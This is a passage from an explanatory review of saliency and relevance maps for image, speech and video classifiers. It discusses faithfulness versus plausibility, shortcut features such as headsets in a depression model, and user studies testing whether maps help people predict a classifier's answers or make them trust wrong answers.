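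This difference is weak evidence about the maps, because angry speech is usually louder throughout. Comparing the marked windows with the full clip is more informative. The windows were 0.43 sones louder than the clip for anger and 0.03 louder for sadness, which fits the expectation that loudness matters more for anger. But the angry windows were 2.55 semitones lower in pitch than the full clip, although experts associate anger with high pitch.

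Nasr and colleagues also compared the marked windows with random ones, a useful control, but they present agreement with experts as evidence of faithfulness when it is evidence of plausibility. A classifier that recognised anger from a microphone's distortion could have a map that marks loud moments because they are distorted.

Moreno and colleagues compared the relevance of each video frame in their depression model with the facial movements visible in that frame. Nose wrinkling was most strongly associated with relevance for severe depression, while the movements of a genuine smile had the most negative association. They take these results as support for the model because they agree with clinical research.

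However, their maps also gave high relevance to headsets and microphones. They attribute this to the training data, in which people wearing such equipment were more often labelled as depressed. This could be a shortcut like the tag on the horse pictures, but nobody has yet checked by editing the videos. A simple test would be to cover the headset and run the model again, which matters more for patients than another comparison with the clinical literature.

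Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps with disease locations marked by radiologists. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than a human benchmark. The gap was largest for areas of disease that were small or had complicated shapes. Doctors might most want help with these areas, but the lack of a mark on a map is a poor reason to stop looking for disease there.

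### Predicting what the classifier will answer

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. During training, participants saw pictures with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw a relevance map. Afterwards they had to predict the classifier's answers for new pictures without maps. This design prevents people from reading the answer off the map. The measure is

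utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

The published scores combine three sessions. A utility of 1 means the maps made no difference. The control group saw maps, made without the classifier, that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
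| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last session, people trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for those trained without maps. The shortcut was easy to describe once noticed, and people had several chances to notice it in the training pictures. These conditions were more favourable than when a classifier relies on a hospital tag that is missing from the pictures a person inspects.

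Maps also helped on the leaf task, which was difficult for people without botanical training, but they helped less. On the ImageNet task, where the classifier had misclassified half the pictures, no map improved people's predictions. Grad-CAM, the most helpful method on the husky task, had the lowest score. With about 30 people in each group, the small differences between methods may be due to chance, but the difference between the husky and ImageNet tasks is large.

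Colin and colleagues also found that faithfulness scores didn't predict which maps would help people. Measures of how complex a map is, and of how hard it is to see what the marked region contains, were better predictors. A map can correctly mark a dog's head without showing whether the classifier used the shape of the ears, the colour of the fur or the texture, and better localisation won't show this either.

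### Trusting a wrong answer

People can also trust a prediction too much because its map looks sensible. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) studied this in *HIVE* with nearly 1,000 participants and four types of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM. In one task, people saw four possible predictions with their explanations and had to choose the correct one. The explanations increased trust even in wrong predictions, and they were too similar for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

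That result makes sense for many pictures. If a classifier mistakes one breed of dog for another, the map may highlight the dog's head, as it would for a correct answer. The z+ maps of VGG-16, for example, hardly differed between the predicted class and the runner-up.

Colin and colleagues object that this type of study simplifies some explanations to make the task manageable, so the comparison between methods is less fair. The objection casts more doubt on which method did best than on the finding that people trusted wrong answers.

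People might also do just as well with something simpler, such as seeing the training pictures most similar to the one being classified. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which found that relevance maps were no more effective than these pictures. Similar pictures need no explanation of colours or baselines, so they are a sensible alternative to include in any trial.

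A trial of people's trust in a model needs cases with known answers, including some the model gets wrong, and it should report how often people accept the model's wrong answers. Increases in confidence and agreement, like those in the trial of the speech and lip timing display, aren't enough, because both could also rise if everyone followed the same misleading display.

### Does failure at one task settle another?

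A method that fails to help people judge single predictions may still be good for debugging. The results of Colin and colleagues support this, because the methods that helped people with the huskies didn't help them with ImageNet errors. A failed trial with lay people also doesn't show that experts would fail, especially if the experts can look at many maps and choose their own test pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues could remove the tag from the horse pictures, paste it elsewhere and run the classifier again. A doctor who sees one map beside one prediction usually can't do any of this, so the horse example is no evidence that the map will help the doctor decide. A hospital that wants to use maps to help doctors decide needs a trial in which doctors make the decision with and without them.
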